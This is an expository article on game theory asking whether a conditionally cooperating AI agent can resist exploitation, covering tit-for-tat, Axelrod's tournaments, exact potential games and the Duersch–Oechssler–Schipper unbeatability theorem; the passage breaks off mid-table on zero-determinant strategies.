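# Can a conditionally cooperating AI agent be made unexploitable?

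## Repeated games, tit-for-tat and potential games

A conditional cooperator decides whether to cooperate based on what the other player has done. Biologists and economists call this behaviour direct reciprocity. When two parties meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's past behaviour, so cooperation can be worthwhile even where it would not be in a single meeting. An AI agent that deals with the same counterpart many times, for instance in setting prices or sharing a resource, can follow such a policy. The counterpart may, however, benefit from the agent's cooperation and give little back. One question in the theory of repeated games is how far an agent can limit this loss while still cooperating.

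### Stage games, repeated games and policies

Game theorists describe a single encounter by listing the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. If the players repeat the encounter, the single-round version is called the stage game.

A two-player stage game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and exchanging their actions exchanges their payoffs. A single function π then gives both players' payoffs. A player who chooses x while the other chooses y receives π(x, y), and the other receives π(y, x). Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) point out in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, is not symmetric. Their theorem, on which much of what follows depends, covers only symmetric two-player games.

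In each round of the repeated game, both players choose an action at the same moment and then see what happened. The history is the record of all actions so far. A policy (usually called a "strategy" in the literature) gives the probability of each action in the next round for every possible history. Some policies use the whole history, while others use only the last round or ignore the history.

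What counts as a loss can depend on how the payoffs are added up. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) gives a general definition that weights each later round by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, but its results concern the limiting case δ = 1, where a player's payoff is the long-run average per round. Duersch and colleagues use the running total instead. A player who falls five points behind in the first round and never recovers them stays five points behind in total, but the gap in the average shrinks towards zero.

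### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. The table below shows the payoffs used in most of the literature, with the row player's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is better whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, they defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Researchers usually also require that two rounds of mutual cooperation earn a player more than one round of exploiting and one of being exploited. Here the totals are 6 and 5, so the players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns defecting.

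Repetition changes the calculation because today's defection can cost something tomorrow. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that another round follows, and that the other player starts by cooperating and from then on copies one's previous action. Three replies are worth comparing:

- Cooperating in every round earns 3 each time, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting in every round earns 5 once and 1 afterwards, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
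- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²).

No reply to tit-for-tat does better than the best of these three: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Always cooperating scores at least as well as always defecting when δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2, and at least as well as alternating when δ is at least 2/3. So when δ is at least 2/3, even a player who cares only about its own points has no reason to defect against tit-for-tat.

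That argument depends heavily on the opponent's policy. Against someone who always defects, the best reply is to defect, however long the game lasts. Cooperation is also undermined if both players know in advance which round is last. Defection is the better choice in that round because nothing follows it. The players then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

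### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

The copying policy in that calculation is tit-for-tat, which plays whatever the opponent played in the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it traditionally opens with cooperation. Many other games have no action that fits the label "cooperate", so Duersch and colleagues allow any first move, and the term has that wider meaning from here on. Tit-for-tat is also easy to implement because, as Ueda (2025) notes in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, imitation doesn't use the payoff values. A player can therefore follow it without knowing what either side earns, although whether it is safe still depends on those payoffs.

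Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the first, in which entrants, mainly experts in game theory, submitted 14 programs at his invitation. Each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Total points determined the ranking. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points per match, just ahead of the runner-up's 500. Two players who cooperated throughout would get 600 each.

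It did this without outscoring a single opponent. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, went back to the full score table and counted the matches each program had won. Tit-for-tat had won none, and on that criterion it finished last. This had to happen. A tit-for-tat player that opens with cooperation can earn the 5 only by defecting against a cooperator, and it defects only if the opponent defected in the round before. Every time it gains 5 points on the opponent, the opponent has already gained 5 points on it. (If it opens with defection it can finish 5 points ahead, for example against a player who always cooperates.)

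In the same table, no program beat tit-for-tat by more than five points over 200 rounds, which is the most that one player can gain on the other in a single round. The runner-up, for example, won by 600 to 595. But a narrow defeat could still leave tit-for-tat with a low score. One opponent beat it by 230 to 225, and both sides earned little more than they would have from 200 rounds of mutual defection.

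The second tournament had 63 programs, and this time the entrants knew the results of the first but not how long the matches would last. Tit-for-tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original Fortran code for the entries and reran the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it has ways to end a run of mutual retaliation and switches to defection against opponents that look random or hostile.

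Both re-examinations suggest that tit-for-tat's victories depended heavily on the setting. Rapoport and colleagues used the first tournament's scores to recompute the outcome for a two-stage format, in which the winners of three groups of five programs met in a final. Over all possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, against 30% for the original runner-up. Knight and colleagues found that the field in the second tournament was unusually cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75%. When they enlarged it to 272 strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entries, in sixteenth place, ahead of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat also fell behind Borufsen's program when each intended action had a 1% chance of being flipped.

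Tournament scores don't measure exploitability, though, because they average over whichever opponents happened to enter. An agent that must not be exploited needs a limit on its losses that holds against any opponent, including one built specifically to beat it. Tit-for-tat's record of narrow defeats is therefore more relevant here than its two tournament wins.

### Relative payoff

To say how far one player is ahead of another, Duersch and colleagues define the relative payoff

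Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x),

which is the payoff of the player choosing x minus the payoff of the opponent choosing y. In the prisoner's dilemma, Δ is 5 for a player who defects against a cooperator and −5 for the cooperator. It is zero if both do the same. Whatever one player gains in relative payoff the other loses, so a game scored this way is zero-sum even if the underlying game leaves plenty of room for mutual benefit.

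Adding up Δ over the rounds gives the opponent's lead. Here are four rounds against a tit-for-tat player that opens with cooperation:

| Round | Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Δ for the opponent | Opponent's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 |

Before the opponent can defect against a cooperating tit-for-tat player again, it has to cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which erases the opponent's lead. The lead therefore never exceeds 5 points. But both players can still score less than they would by cooperating throughout. After these four rounds the opponent has 11 points and the tit-for-tat player 6, while steady cooperation would have given them 12 each.

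### Exact potential games

Whether the lead stays bounded in other games turns out to depend on a property that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if one common function records every player's gain from changing their own action. For a symmetric two-player game this means that there is a function P such that, for any actions x and x′ of one player and any action y of the other,

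π(x, y) − π(x′, y) = P(x, y) − P(x′, y)

and

π(x, y) − π(x′, y) = P(y, x) − P(y, x′).

The left-hand side is what a player gains by playing x instead of x′ while the other player stays at y. Under the first equation, P changes by exactly this amount when the row player switches, and under the second, the same holds for the column player. P need not equal either player's payoff as long as its differences match these gains.

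For the prisoner's dilemma, we can fill in P cell by cell. The starting value is arbitrary, so we can set P to 0 at mutual cooperation. If either player switches to defection, that player's payoff rises from 3 to 5, so P must be 2 in both cells with a single defector. If the remaining cooperator also defects, that player's payoff rises from 0 to 1, so P must be 3 at mutual defection.

| Potential P | Other cooperates | Other defects |
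|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 3 |

Both routes from mutual cooperation to mutual defection give 3, so the table is consistent and the prisoner's dilemma is an exact potential game.

The potential P is highest where both players defect, the worst outcome for them jointly. This is because P tracks each player's incentive to change their own action and leaves out the effect on the other player. Ueda (2021) points out that a maximum of the potential is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which neither player gains by moving alone, and in the one-round prisoner's dilemma the only such combination is mutual defection. In the MIT lecture slides *Potential Games*, Yildiz (2024) lists the prisoner's dilemma as an example and remarks that games of this class can contain considerable conflict. So finding a potential does not show that the players' interests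 agree.

Duersch and colleagues proved that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in a repeated symmetric two-player game exactly when the stage game is an exact potential game. Essentially unbeatable means that no opponent can ever lead it in total payoff by more than the largest one-round difference. In any other symmetric game, such as rock-paper-scissors, some opponent can build a larger lead against tit-for-tat, although a different conditional policy may still resist exploitation.

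### Fixed policies and learning

The theorem concerns a player whose rule never changes. Tit-for-tat responds to the opponent's moves, but it follows the same rule in every round. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* define learning as modifying one's policy on the basis of the history, so a policy that was trained beforehand and then frozen counts as fixed. Most of the top programs in the 272-strategy tournament were fixed in this sense, because an optimisation procedure had set their rules before the matches began. Three situations need to be distinguished, since a guarantee for one may not apply to the others.

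One case is a fixed policy facing any opponent. Duersch and colleagues allow the opponent to be infinitely patient, make no mistakes, and know the imitator's rule and first move. A bound that holds against such an opponent also holds against every weaker one, including one that learns during play.

When a fixed policy plays against a learner, the open question is usually what the learner will end up doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that judges its actions only by what each would have earned against the opponent's actual moves will settle on defection, because defection earns more in any single round. Tit-for-tat is still guaranteed never to fall more than five points behind this learner, but once the learner settles on defection, both players earn 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating.

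An agent whose policy learns during play can lose the protection that tit-for-tat has, even in a potential game. Duersch and colleagues give the example of fictitious play, a learning rule that plays the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In their version of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they earn 4 and 1 respectively. If both swerve, they earn 3 each, and if both go straight, they earn nothing. Chicken is a potential game, so no opponent can get more than 3 points ahead of tit-for-tat. But if an opponent goes straight in every round, an agent using fictitious play comes to expect this and swerves, because that is the best reply. From then on, it falls another 3 points behind in each round.

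## Deciding what the policy must guarantee

The swerving agent in chicken falls steadily behind its opponent, but it earns 1 point a round, whereas going straight against the same opponent would earn it nothing. Whether this agent is being exploited depends on which of the several definitions in the literature is used. Different definitions require different policies, so a designer has to choose a definition first.

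The version of chicken introduced above separates these definitions well. Its payoffs are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the formulas below, yₜ is the agent's action in round t, xₜ is the opponent's, and the first round is t = 0.

### A limit on the opponent's lead

One requirement is that the agent never falls far behind. Duersch and colleagues write their condition for being essentially unbeatable as

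Δ(x₀, y₀) + Δ(x₁, y₁) + … + Δ(x_T, y_T) ≤ max Δ(x, y), for every T.

The left-hand side is the opponent's lead after round T. The right-hand side is the largest one-round difference, which gives the limit of 3 points for tit-for-tat in chicken.

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) also defines a weaker requirement, the absence of a money pump, which means the opponent's lead only has to stay below some fixed number M, however long the game lasts. Suppose a game has three actions, low, middle and high, and the player with the higher action always finishes the round one point ahead. The agent starts at low and follows a rule called imitate-if-better, copying the opponent's last action only if that action earned more than the agent's own. The opponent can build a 2-point lead by playing middle and then high. After that the agent stays at high, which no action beats,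 so the lead is capped at 2 points, twice the largest one-round difference.

Both requirements use running totals, since the average gap per round can stay small even when the total lead grows without limit. If the lead equaled the square root of the number of rounds, it would reach 100 points after 10,000 rounds, but the average gap would be only 0.01 points per round.

Neither requirement specifies how much the agent earns. Ueda proved that in a potential game, tit-for-tat makes the two players' long-run average payoffs equal, and that this is the only linear relation it can enforce between them. In chicken, both players can average 3 or both can average 0.

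### The agent's security level

A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

v = max over α of min over x of π(α, x),

where α is a mixed action, meaning a probability for each action, and π(α, x) is the expected payoff. If the agent in chicken swerves with probability p, it earns 4 − p on average against an opponent who swerves and p against one who goes straight. The lower of these is p, so the agent does best to swerve every time, and v = 1. A policy that protects the security level keeps the agent's long-run average at v or above against every opponent.

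Tit-for-tat fails this test in chicken. If it opens by swerving against an opponent who always goes straight, it earns 1 point in the first round, the opponent earns 4, and neither earns anything afterwards. If the agent had swerved in every round of a 100-round game, it would have earned 100 points and the opponent 400.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, tit-for-tat protects its security level of 1, the payoff from mutual defection. It can score less than that in the first round, but between any two rounds in which it cooperates and the opponent defects, it gets 5 points by defecting while the opponent cooperates. Its long-run average therefore cannot drop below 1.

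No other policy can solve the problem in chicken. Against an opponent who always goes straight, the only thing that matters is how often the agent swerves:

| Share of rounds in which the agent swerves | Agent's average | Opponent's average | Growth of the lead per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| All | 1 | 4 | 3 |

To average 1, the agent has to swerve in almost every round, and each swerve puts it another 3 points behind. An agent in this game can limit the opponent's lead or protect its own security level, but it can't guarantee both.

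### No profit from departing from cooperation

A designer may care less about the score than about the opponent's incentives. Let R be what each player earns from steady mutual cooperation, which is 3 both in chicken and in the prisoner's dilemma. The requirement is then that

the opponent's long-run average ≤ R, whatever policy the opponent uses.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) points out that if the agent also cooperates with anyone who cooperates, the opponent maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully. In chicken, tit-for-tat is one such policy if it starts by swerving. An opponent who always goes straight against it earns nothing after the first round, when it could earn 3 points a round by swerving.

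This requirement lets the agent fall behind. If the agent swerves half the time against the same opponent, the opponent's lead grows by 1.5 points a round without limit, but the opponent earns only 2 points a round and would have earned more by cooperating.

It also conflicts with the security level. To hold the opponent to an average of 3, the agent can swerve in at most three quarters of the rounds, and then it earns at most 0.75. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) met this conflict in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, where they designed a learning algorithm that opponents would have no incentive to bully. They could not also guarantee the security level against every opponent. Their guarantee excludes opponents who earn more than a fair share when the agent plays safe, because those opponents may be exploiting the agent.

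They argue that an agent playing Chicken should not just give the best reply to an opponent who always goes straight, because anyone who expects that reply has a reason to go straight. But they acknowledge that if the opponent is truly committed, refusing to swerve leaves both players with nothing. Refusing therefore makes sense if whoever chose the opponent's policy will check how much that policy earns and can change it. If nobody will revise the policy, the agent loses a point a round by refusing and deters no one.

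The designer also has to decide what counts as cooperation. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of chicken, each player earns 0.5 if both swerve, and if only one goes straight, that player earns 1 and the other 0.25. Taking turns at going straight gives each an average of 0.625, more than they get by swerving together. DiGiovanni and Tewari define the fair outcome as the one that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels, which here is taking turns. With the payoffs in the table above, the same rule selects mutual swerving, because swerving together gives each player 2 points more than the security level and taking turns gives only 1.5 more.

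### The opponent's Stackelberg value

The last requirement comes from research on learning algorithms. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, considers a leader who commits to an action, possibly a randomised one, and a follower who gives the best reply. The most that the leader can earn in this way is the Stackelberg value:

SV = max over α of π(α, b(α)),

where b(α) is the follower's best reply to α. The agent is in the follower's position, and the requirement is that the opponent's long-run average should not exceed SV.

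In chicken, if the opponent commits to going straight with probability s, the agent expects 3 − 2s from swerving and 4 − 4s from going straight, so it swerves once s is above one half. The opponent then earns 3 + s, which is highest when it always goes straight. The Stackelberg value is therefore 4, the largest payoff in the game, so every policy meets the requirement, including fictitious play, which lets the opponent earn 4 round after round.

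In the prisoner's dilemma the same requirement is too strict. The follower's best reply is always to defect, so the leader should defect too, and the Stackelberg value is 1. Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value by a margin that doesn't vanish over time. By that definition every agent that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is manipulable, because its opponent earns 3, even though the agent also earns 3 instead of 1.

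The definition fits its original purpose better. It rules out opponents who mislead a learner by changing their behaviour during the game, and some learners satisfy it. A theorem in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) covers learners with no swap regret, meaning that in hindsight they could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it. In some settings, an outsider also wants agents not to cooperate. If two sellers both keep their prices high, their customers pay more, and Hartline discusses how a regulator might favour algorithms that settle on competitive prices.

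### Why cooperation needs its own requirement

In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy of always defecting meets all of these requirements. It is never behind after any round. It earns at least 1 in every round, and its opponent earns at most 1. Duersch and colleagues count it as an imitation rule because their definition requires an imitator to copy the opponent only after the opponent has earned strictly more, which never happens against a constant defector. In the table below, tit-for-tat opens by cooperating or, in chicken, by swerving.

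| Game and policy | Limits the lead | Protects the security level | Opponent's average at most R | Opponent's average at most SV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always defect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always cooperate | No | No | No | No |
| **Chicken** | | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always go straight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
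| Always swerve | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent that never cooperates can satisfy a specification that lists only protections against exploitation. The designer also has to require the agent to cooperate with cooperators, or at least with a copy of itself.

### Partners and rivals

Evolutionary game theorists, who study which strategies spread in a population, call the two options partner and rival strategies. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) drew the distinction in *Partners or rivals?*, where they called rival strategies "competitive". Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, define both by long-run average payoffs. A rival never earns less than its opponent. A partner earns R against a copy of itself, and if the opponent's defection pushes the partner's average below R, the opponent's average is below R too.

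Generous tit-for-tat shows how far the two can diverge. It cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and sometimes after the opponent defects. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma it forgives a quarter of defections. An opponent who always defects then averages 2 points a round and the agent only 0.75, so the gap grows by 1.25 points a round. But the opponent would average 3 by always cooperating, and no other way of playing would earn it more. The policy is therefore a partner but not a rival. Harvard's press release *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies foster cooperation* (2018) similarly describes a player with a partner strategy as accepting that the other person sometimes gets more, but making cooperation that person's best option.

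Tit-for-tat that opens with cooperation is both a partner and a rival if nobody makes mistakes and only long-run averages count. If the game may end after any round, no policy can be both in the strict sense. A policy that cooperates with a copy of itself must allow cooperation before the other player has cooperated. An opponent who defects from the start then takes a lead that it may never lose. The definition of "essentially unbeatable" avoids this problem by allowing a lead of one round.

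Mistakes make the combination much rarer. The agent has to forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish deliberate ones to be a rival, but it can't tell which kind it has seen. Murase and Baek consider the 65,536 deterministic strategies that depend on the last two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Of these, 7,639 restore cooperation with a copy of themselves when mistakes are rare, 2,144 never lose to any opponent, and only eight do both.

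### Relative or absolute payoff

One argument for judging an agent by relative payoff is that the test is demanding. Duersch and colleagues assume an all-knowing opponent that cares only about the difference in score, so if that opponent cannot get far ahead, no opponent can. They also argue that when decision rules compete, people abandon those that do badly against a clever opponent. Their interest in imitation began with an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a Cournot duopoly, a market where two firms each decide how much to produce. On average, the human players easily beat every learning program except the one that imitated the more successful player.

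However, the opponent who can build the largest lead isn't necessarily the one who can do the most harm. If the agent plays tit-for-tat in 100 rounds of chicken, an opponent who always goes straight finishes only 3 points ahead, but the agent scores 299 points less than if both had always swerved. A test based on the difference in score would barely detect that loss.

Relative payoff also leaves out the reason for cooperating. A game scored by relative payoff is always zero-sum, but Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that in most realistic situations the players' interests are not strictly opposed. An action x* that never earns less than the opponent's action x satisfies Δ(x*, x) ≥ 0 for every x, which is a standard condition for evolutionary stability in a finite population. In the prisoner's dilemma that action is to defect, and in chicken it is to go straight. Duersch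 and colleagues cite a similar result by Fernando Vega-Redondo for Cournot markets in which every firm imitates the most successful one. If the firms occasionally make small mistakes, they end up at the competitive output, where the price is no higher than the cost of producing one more unit. No firm earns less than its rivals, but they all miss out on the profits they could have made by restricting output.

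The size of the population affects which measure predicts survival. Murase and Baek report that rivals do well in head-to-head matches and in small populations, while partners do well in large ones. If only two agents compete and the higher scorer survives, lowering the other's score is as useful as raising one's own. In a large population, lowering one opponent's score barely improves an agent's standing against everyone else. Two partners earning 3 each also outscore two rivals earning 1 each. Extortionate strategies, which take the larger share of any gains from cooperation, are rivals, and they do poorly when everyone plays everyone.

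A limit on the opponent's lead suits an agent whose survival depends on its rank against the same few competitors. A user who sends an agent to trade or negotiate usually cares about how much it brings back, so the security level and the gains from cooperation matter more, and a moderate deficit against a counterpart may be acceptable. If many counterparts can learn how the agent behaves and adjust to it, its designer also has good reason to want a partner policy, because the policy then affects how they choose to treat the agent. In chicken, this designer still has to decide whether the agent should give up its guaranteed point a round to discourage opponents from always going straight.

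## What tit-for-tat guarantees in a potential game

A designer who mainly wants to limit the opponent's lead can rely on tit-for-tat in exact potential games, where it keeps that lead within the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. Tit-for-tat does not guarantee this limit in any other symmetric game. Duersch and colleagues proved both results for two-player games with a compact action set and continuous payoffs.

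The conditions "compact" and "continuous" matter only when there are infinitely many actions, as with prices or quantities, because every game with finitely many actions meets them. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, like the range from 0 to 6 inclusive. Payoffs are continuous if they don't jump when an action changes slightly. Together these conditions ensure that a largest one-round difference exists.

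The theorem requires the agent to see the opponent's last action correctly and copy it without error, but it allows the opponent any strategy. Since tit-for-tat never randomises, an opponent that knows the agent's first move can work out every later reply, so choosing a strategy amounts to choosing a list of actions x₀, x₁, x₂, …. The theorem holds for every list and after every round, so the opponent can't gain by randomising or by choosing when to stop.

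### From a potential to the strength of an action

The proof starts by showing that in a potential game each action has a fixed strength, and that a player's one-round lead is the strength of its own action minus the strength of the other's. Ueda gives an elementary derivation. The two equations that define a potential P have the same left-hand side, so their right-hand sides are equal:

P(x, y) − P(x′, y) = P(y, x) − P(y, x′).

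If x′ = y, the second term on each side is P(y, y). These terms cancel, leaving P(x, y) = P(y, x), so the potential stays the same when the players exchange actions.

Now choose any action r as a reference point. By the definition of a potential,

π(x, y) = π(r, y) + P(x, y) − P(r, y)

and

π(y, x) = π(r, x) + P(y, x) − P(r, x).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(x, y) and P(y, x), which are equal. What remains is

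Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y), where f(x) = P(r, x) − π(r, x).

The function f gives the strength of each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as the reference point, the earlier tables give cooperation a strength of 0 − 3 = −3 and defection a strength of 2 − 0 = 2. Only the difference of 5 between them matters, so we can add 3 to both and use 0 for cooperation and 5 for defection.

### Why the opponent's gains cancel

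After the first round, tit-for-tat's action is always the opponent's previous one. The opponent's lead after round T is therefore

[f(x₀) − f(y₀)] + [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] + … + [f(x_T) − f(x_{T−1})].

Each strength added in one round is subtracted in the next, so everything cancels except f(x_T) − f(y₀), which equals Δ(x_T, y₀). Because this is a one-round difference, it can't exceed the largest one.

For the earlier four-round run of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the opponent plays defect, defect, cooperate, defect, the sum is

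(5 − 0) + (5 − 5) + (0 − 5) + (5 − 0) = 5 + 0 − 5 + 5 = 5.

The opponent's lead over the agent depends only on the opponent's latest action and the agent's first one. So an opponent gets no further ahead by moving to its strongest action gradually than by moving there at once. Duersch and colleagues make this point when they compare one large step with several small ones.

The formula also shows how far the first move can put the agent behind. An agent that opens with its strongest action, which is defection in the prisoner's dilemma, can never be behind, because no later action of the opponent can be stronger. An agent that opens with cooperation risks a 5-point deficit for a chance to cooperate from the start.

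Duersch and colleagues extend this half of the theorem to a wider class of imitators. A player in this class copies the opponent's action whenever the opponent earned strictly more, and otherwise either copies it or repeats its own. The player therefore repeats its own action only when that action earned at least as much as the opponent's, so the opponent's lead can only be smaller than the formula allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the class includes grim trigger, which defects forever after the opponent's first defection.

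The guarantee does not cover more forgiving policies. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so an opponent that defects every other round outscores it by 5 points every two rounds. Pavlov repeats its last action if that earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. Against a constant defector, it alternates between cooperation and defection, so the defector also outscores Pavlov by 5 points every two rounds.

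### Why tit-for-tat fails in every other symmetric game

Take the earlier game with actions low, middle and high, in which the player with the higher action always finishes the round one point ahead. An opponent can play these actions in a repeating cycle, with tit-for-tat always one step behind:

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Low | 1 |
| High | Middle | 1 |
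| Low | High | −1 |

The opponent gains 1 point every three rounds, for as long as the game lasts. This can happen without a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and here no action beats high. It happens because the differences don't add up. High beats middle by 1 and middle beats low by 1, yet high beats low by only 1, so the opponent gains 2 points by moving from low to middle to high and loses only 1 by returning to low. If high beat low by 2, the actions would have strengths of 0, 1 and 2, and tit-for-tat would be safe.

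The general proof uses the same kind of cycle. Let a, b and c be any three actions, and let the opponent play them in that order over and over. Once tit-for-tat is following, each cycle earns the opponent

Δ(b, a) + Δ(c, b) + Δ(a, c).

If this sum is positive, the opponent's lead grows without limit. If it is negative, the opponent can play the cycle in reverse, which changes the sign of every term and makes the sum positive. Tit-for-tat is safe only if the sum is zero for every choice of three actions. Since Δ(b, a) = −Δ(a, b), this means

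Δ(a, b) = Δ(a, c) + Δ(c, b).

If we keep c fixed and define f(x) = Δ(x, c), the equation becomes Δ(a, b) = f(a) − f(b), so f gives each action a strength. The function P(x, y) = π(x, y) + f(y) is then a potential. When the first player changes x, f(y) stays the same, so P changes by exactly that player's gain. Swapping x and y leaves P unchanged, because π(x, y) − π(y, x) = f(x) − f(y), so P also changes by the other player's gain when that player changes y. For the prisoner's dilemma, P takes the values 3, 5, 5 and 6, which are the potentials in the earlier table with 3 added to each.

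In a symmetric game, therefore, either tit-for-tat's deficit never exceeds one round's difference, or some opponent can use it as a money pump. In the second case, other policies may still limit the deficit, as imitate-if-better does in the game with low, middle and high.

*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes the condition another way. Suppose the actions are ordered, and consider how a player's relative payoff changes when it moves from a lower action to a higher one. The paper shows that if this change never shrinks as the opponent's action gets higher, it never grows either, and vice versa, because one player's gain in relative payoff is the other's loss. The change therefore doesn't depend on the opponent's action. In a potential game, this makes the strongest action the best choice for relative payoff whatever the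 opponent does.

### Two-action games and economic examples

Every symmetric game with two actions is an exact potential game. The players' payoffs are equal when they choose the same action, and when they choose different actions, one action earns some amount d more than the other. If the stronger action is given a strength of d and the weaker one a strength of 0, the difference in strength always equals the difference in payoff.

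With three or more actions the differences have to add up exactly, and in a game with arbitrary payoffs they almost never will. But many standard economic models have a structure that makes them add up. Duersch and colleagues show that it is enough if the payoff has the form

π(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + w(x, y), where w(x, y) = w(y, x).

The shared term w contributes equally to both players' payoffs, so it drops out of the difference. The strength of an action is then f(x) = u(x) − v(x). Several of their examples have this form:

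| Game | Payoff of the player choosing x | Strength of x |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot duopoly with linear demand | x(b − x − y) − k(x) | bx − x² − k(x) |
| Price competition with differentiated products | (x − k)(a + by − x/2) | (a + k/2 + bk)x − x²/2 |
| Public good | g(x, y) − k(x) | −k(x) |
| Common pool resource | k(e − x) + x(a − b(x + y)) | (a − k)x − bx² |
| Minimum effort | min(x, y) − k(x) | −k(x) |

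In the first, third and fifth rows, k(x) is the cost of choosing x. In price competition, k is the cost of producing one unit, and the firms sell similar but not identical goods. In the common pool game, each player divides an endowment e between a shared resource, such as a fishery, and an outside activity that returns k per unit. The benefit g of the public good is the same for both players, so the one that contributes less earns more than the other by the difference in cost. The same is true of the minimum effort game, where the benefit to both players depends on the lower of their two efforts.

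As a worked case, take the Cournot duopoly with b = 12 and no production costs, and let each firm produce between 0 and 6 units. The price is 12 minus total output. (With larger quantities this formula would produce negative prices, which is why Duersch and colleagues call the game "quasi" Cournot.)

| Quantity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strength, 12x − x²** | 0 | 11 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 35 | 36 |

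Suppose the tit-for-tat firm opens with 3 units. If the opponent also produces 3, the price is 6 and each firm earns 18. If the opponent produces 6 instead, the price falls to 3, and the opponent earns 18 while the tit-for-tat firm earns 9. The opponent leads by 9, which is 36 − 27. In the next round the tit-for-tat firm produces 6. If the opponent stays at 6, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything. An opponent that raises its output gradually to 4, 5 and then 6 adds 5, 3 and 1 to its lead, for the same total of 9.

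The theorem's general limit for this game is 36 points, the difference between producing 6 units and producing nothing, but an agent that opens with 3 units can never fall more than 9 points behind. In games with many actions, a designer who knows the payoffs can therefore lower the possible deficit considerably by choosing the first move well.

The guarantee also depends on whom the agent copies. Ueda considers two firms that both sell apple juice and orange juice. At one firm, Alice sets the output of apple juice and Bob sets the output of orange juice. Alice copies Bob, aiming to earn at least as much as he does. Even if the two markets are identical and Alice makes the same choices as Bob, his competitor may be more accommodating than hers, and then he earns more in every round. Copying a colleague is unbeatable only if each player's payoff depends solely on their own action. Almost every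 game of strategic interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, fails this condition.

### Tit-for-tat as a zero-determinant strategy

A separate line of research arrived at the same class of games. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player can sometimes fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs without any help from the opponent. They studied policies that look only at the last round, which in the prisoner's dilemma consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome. For each outcome, compare that probability with what the player would do by simply repeating its own last action. If the four differences equal

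α × (own payoff) + β × (opponent's payoff) + γ

for some constants α, β and γ, then the long-run averages s and s′ of the player and the opponent satisfy αs + βs′ + γ = 0, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called these policies zero-determinant strategies because, in their derivation, the relation appears when a certain determinant is zero.

Tit-for-tat is one of them, as the following table shows. Each column gives the player's own last action and then the opponent's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

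| | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
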